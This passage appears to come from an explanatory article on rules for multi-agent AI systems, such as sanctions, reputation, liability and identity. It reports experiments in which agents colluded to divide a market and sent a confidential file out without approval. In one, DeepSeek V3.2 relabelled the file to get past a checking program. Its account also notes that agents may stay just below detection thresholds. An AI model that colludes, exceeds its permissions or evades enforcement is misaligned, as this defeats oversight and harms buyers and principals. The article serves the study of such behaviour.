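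For example, Ana and Ben could sign a contract requiring a tenant whose agent holds several flats to pay the other $150. If Ben's agent held one flat, Ana would then earn $350 instead of $500 by holding several, so she would do better to hold one and get $400. Under mediation, both could let a trusted program decide how many flats to hold. It would hold one for each of them if both took part, but several for a tenant who took part alone.

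In the table, 0 per cent is what players get when everybody defects, and 100 per cent is what they get when everybody cooperates. The last column shows what happened when the researchers simulated users switching to whichever models did best.

| Rule | Average result | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, with the partner's record and those of its past partners | 23% | Not calculated |
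| Reputation, with only the partner's record | 32% | Not calculated |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Without a rule, the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games, and users abandoned it because other models exploited it. This supports the worry that competition will drive out models trained to behave well unless there are good rules.

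Reputation did badly, even though it can provably support cooperation as an equilibrium. Models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record. A review system for agents may therefore fail even if its records are accurate.

The games were small, and a program enforced every contract perfectly. Universal defection was still an equilibrium under every rule. Since two shops could use the same kind of contract to keep prices high, somebody would have to decide which contracts to allow.

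### Matching rules to failures

| Rule | What it could mean in the town | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Each agent has a lasting ID linked to its principal | One person posing as many |
| Reputation | Landlords can see how often an agent cancels | Broken promises to strangers |
| Liability | Ana pays for losses her agent causes | Harm that the agent has no reason to count |
| Sanctions | Agents that break the rules lose access to listings | Collusion and cheating on agreements |
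| Market design | Agents see rival landlords' rents only after a delay | Collusion that depends on watching rivals |
| Resource limits | The listing service charges for searches or caps them | Overuse |

Most of these rules depend on identity, because an agent that can return under a new name loses little from a bad record or a ban. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) proposes lasting cryptographic identities, records that nobody can secretly alter, and contracts that a program checks. Tewolde and colleagues connect their work to research by Chan and colleagues (2025) on the infrastructure that agents need to deal with one another.

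Limits on shared resources are easy to calculate in a simple model. In the listing service example, ten tenants' agents each made 20 searches when 11 would have been best for everyone. At 11 searches each, one more search by any agent costs the other nine tenants 99 cents in total. If the service charged 99 cents per search, each agent would stop at 11. A cap of 11 would have the same effect, but it would treat someone who urgently needs a home the same as someone who is just looking, while a charge would be hardest on people with little money.

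A visible cap can also lead some agents to request more than they need. In *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, Abdullah X (2026) had four agents request shares of computing power, with a limit of 30 units each. When agents that needed less than 30 could see the limit, more of them asked for exactly 30, but at most 16 out of 256. None did so after he told them to request only what they needed.

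Truong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, warn that sanctions can also go wrong, for example when one punishment provokes another. They argue that agents need to understand sanctions, which should also be legitimate, proportionate and reversible. If a town permanently banned an agent for one mistaken hold, the ban would seriously harm the agent's principal and give the agent no reason to improve.

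### Who pays when agents cause harm?

California's AB 316 already prevents people from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system acted on its own. But Anita Srinivasan (2026), writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, points out that the law doesn't settle who pays when agents from several developers combine without anyone's direct approval.

Suppose two agents together cost a tenant $10,000, and a court finds one developer 70 per cent at fault and the other 30 per cent. Under proportional liability, they owe $7,000 and $3,000, so the tenant loses part of the money if one is bankrupt. Under joint and several liability, the tenant can collect the full $10,000 from either developer. Srinivasan also suggests presuming that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible unless that developer can show otherwise. She recommends that agents log each time they pass work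 to one another, and that standards link each agent to its developer, because even a complete log is little use if nobody can tell who developed the agents in it.

Other existing rules were not written for AI agents. Renters have sued landlords under competition law for sharing data through pricing software, but the settlements didn't establish that the landlords broke the law. Western Australia restricts when petrol stations may change their prices, a form of market design whose effect on prices is disputed.

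### Fining agents that divide a market

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested whether sanctions could stop AI agents from colluding. Two agents ran firms that sold the same two products, and each agent chose how much of each product to make in every round. Prices fell as the firms' total output rose, a setup economists call Cournot competition.

The researchers based the market on an earlier experiment in which AI firms had divided the products between them. In that experiment, each product's price was $100 minus 50 cents for every unit made. Each firm could make one product for $40 a unit and the other for $50, and the cheaper product was different for each firm. At the Nash equilibrium, each firm makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other, the price is about $63, and each firm's profit is about $1,444 a round. If each firm instead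 makes 60 units of its cheaper product and none of the other, the price rises to $70 and each firm's profit rises to $1,800.

The experiment had three conditions. In one, the agents maximised profit. In another, their instructions also banned collusion and dividing the market. In the last, a program checked public data for signs of collusion. It could warn a firm, fine it 35, 75 or 100 per cent of a round's profit, and eventually suspend it. Firms that competed again could recover their good standing. Each round, both agents received a notice of their status and possible penalties, but the program never overrode their decisions.

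Sanctions deter collusion if

*pS* ≥ Δπ,

where *p* is the chance of punishment, *S* is its cost and Δπ is the extra profit from collusion. In the example, Δπ is $356. If the program catches half of all violations, a fine of 35 per cent of $1,800 has an expected cost of only $315, which is too little. A fine of 75 per cent has an expected cost of $675, which is enough.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measured concentration by squaring each firm's share of a product's sales and adding the results. In the example, concentration is 0.54 at the Nash equilibrium and 1 when each firm sells only its own product. They also measured how unevenly each firm divided its output between the products, and combined the two measures into a collusion score from 0 to 4.

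The experiment used all six possible pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, including each model with a copy of itself. Each pairing played 15 times per condition, for 90 runs per condition. The effect sizes in the table are differences divided by the typical spread between runs. Researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large.

| Measure | No rule | Written ban | Sanctions | Effect size, sanctions against no rule | Effect size, sanctions against ban |
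|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 | 1.28 | 1.21 |
| Concentration above equilibrium | 49% | 42% | 18% | 1.05 | 0.92 |
| Specialisation above equilibrium | 137% | 125% | 27% | 1.51 | 1.50 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% | – | – |

Sanctions reduced the collusion score for all six pairings. The written ban had little effect overall, and two copies of GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it. Agents still broke the rules under sanctions, and the program intervened in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines.

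It is less clear whether buyers benefited. The program punished concentration and specialisation, and the researchers used the same features to measure success, so the agents may have learned only to avoid showing them. Profits fell by about 16 per cent, but fines account for some of the drop. Specialisation also isn't always bad, since it lets each firm make what it can make most cheaply. A better test would report the prices buyers paid and look for forms of collusion the program wasn't designed to detect. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to stay just below fixed thresholds.

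### When a written rule was enough

In another of X's experiments, a detailed written rule prevented every violation. An agent with a confidential file could use a specialist in its own organisation, ask for approval to use an outside one, or break the rules by sending the file out without approval. With no written rule, agents sent the file out without approval in 46 of 384 runs. A short written rule reduced the number to 27, and a detailed one reduced it to zero. A program that blocked forbidden transfers also reduced it to zero, although agents still attempted such transfers in 51 runs.

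The two experiments may have had different results because their rules required different things. Under the detailed rule, one agent had to avoid a particular action, and it lost little by asking for approval. The ban on collusion required two agents to avoid a profitable pattern that neither produced alone. Neither experiment tested this explanation. Written rules may be enough for simple prohibitions, but the Cournot results are a reason not to rely on them when breaking the rules is very profitable.

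Other rules can make agents more dangerous to one another. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (Chen, 2026) reports 33,924 games in which three agents had to contribute enough to a common fund. Changing only the rule about which agents to eliminate when the fund fell short changed the average share eliminated by 22 to 58 percentage points, depending on the model. For six of the seven models, the safest rule was to eliminate nobody until the end and then everybody if the fund was still short. For the seventh, Gemini 3 Pro, it was to eliminate the richest agent.

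Eliminating the poorest agent was not clearly the safest rule for any model. Some agents deliberately gave nothing so that the poorest would be eliminated. With GPT-5.1, naming the poorest agent for elimination, without changing the payoffs, raised the share of games in which this happened from 22 to 81 per cent. A town should therefore test its rules with the models people use, and repeat the tests when the models change.

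### Speed, escape, loopholes and power

Rules written for people may be too slow for AI agents. Trivedi and colleagues note that developers can change an AI system within days, while laws and customs may take months or years to change. Automatic enforcement partly solves this problem. In the Cournot experiment, the first sanction took effect after about five rounds on average. A council could take its time deciding what counts as unfair and have a program apply the decision quickly, but people would still have to revise the rule when agents found ways around it.

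Operators may also move to places without such rules. The town could respond by tying the rules to something operators need, such as its listing service. If the service accepted holds only from agents with an approved identity, a foreign company would have to comply to serve tenants there. The requirement works only while landlords use the service. If a rival site with no charge attracted most of the flats, the town would need a law that covered both sites, or an agreement with its neighbours.

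Capable agents may look for loopholes. X tested a weaker program that checked a file's current label instead of its original restrictions. Some agents relabelled the file and then sent it out, which produced 22 violations. The model DeepSeek V3.2 caused 18 of them, though nobody had told it to look for a way around the program. Checking the original restrictions closed this loophole, but designers can close only the loopholes they know about. This is the best argument for combining rules with training, since a prosocial agent has less reason to look for loopholes.

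The objection about power is harder to answer, because whoever writes the rules decides which harms count and who bears them. A landlords' association could call it collusion when tenants' agents agree to limit their bids, yet call its own shared pricing efficient. An identity system could also let officials track every search a tenant makes.

Truong and colleagues argue that even if AI could eventually run agents' institutions itself, people should have a say in the values built into them, because people bear the consequences. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) similarly calls for legitimate human authority over a group's goals and acceptable risks. Public rules protect only people who can influence or challenge them, so a town could publish its rules, let people appeal against sanctions and require a vote before any change. The program in the Cournot experiment had some of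 these features, since it published its rules before play began and recorded every sanction.
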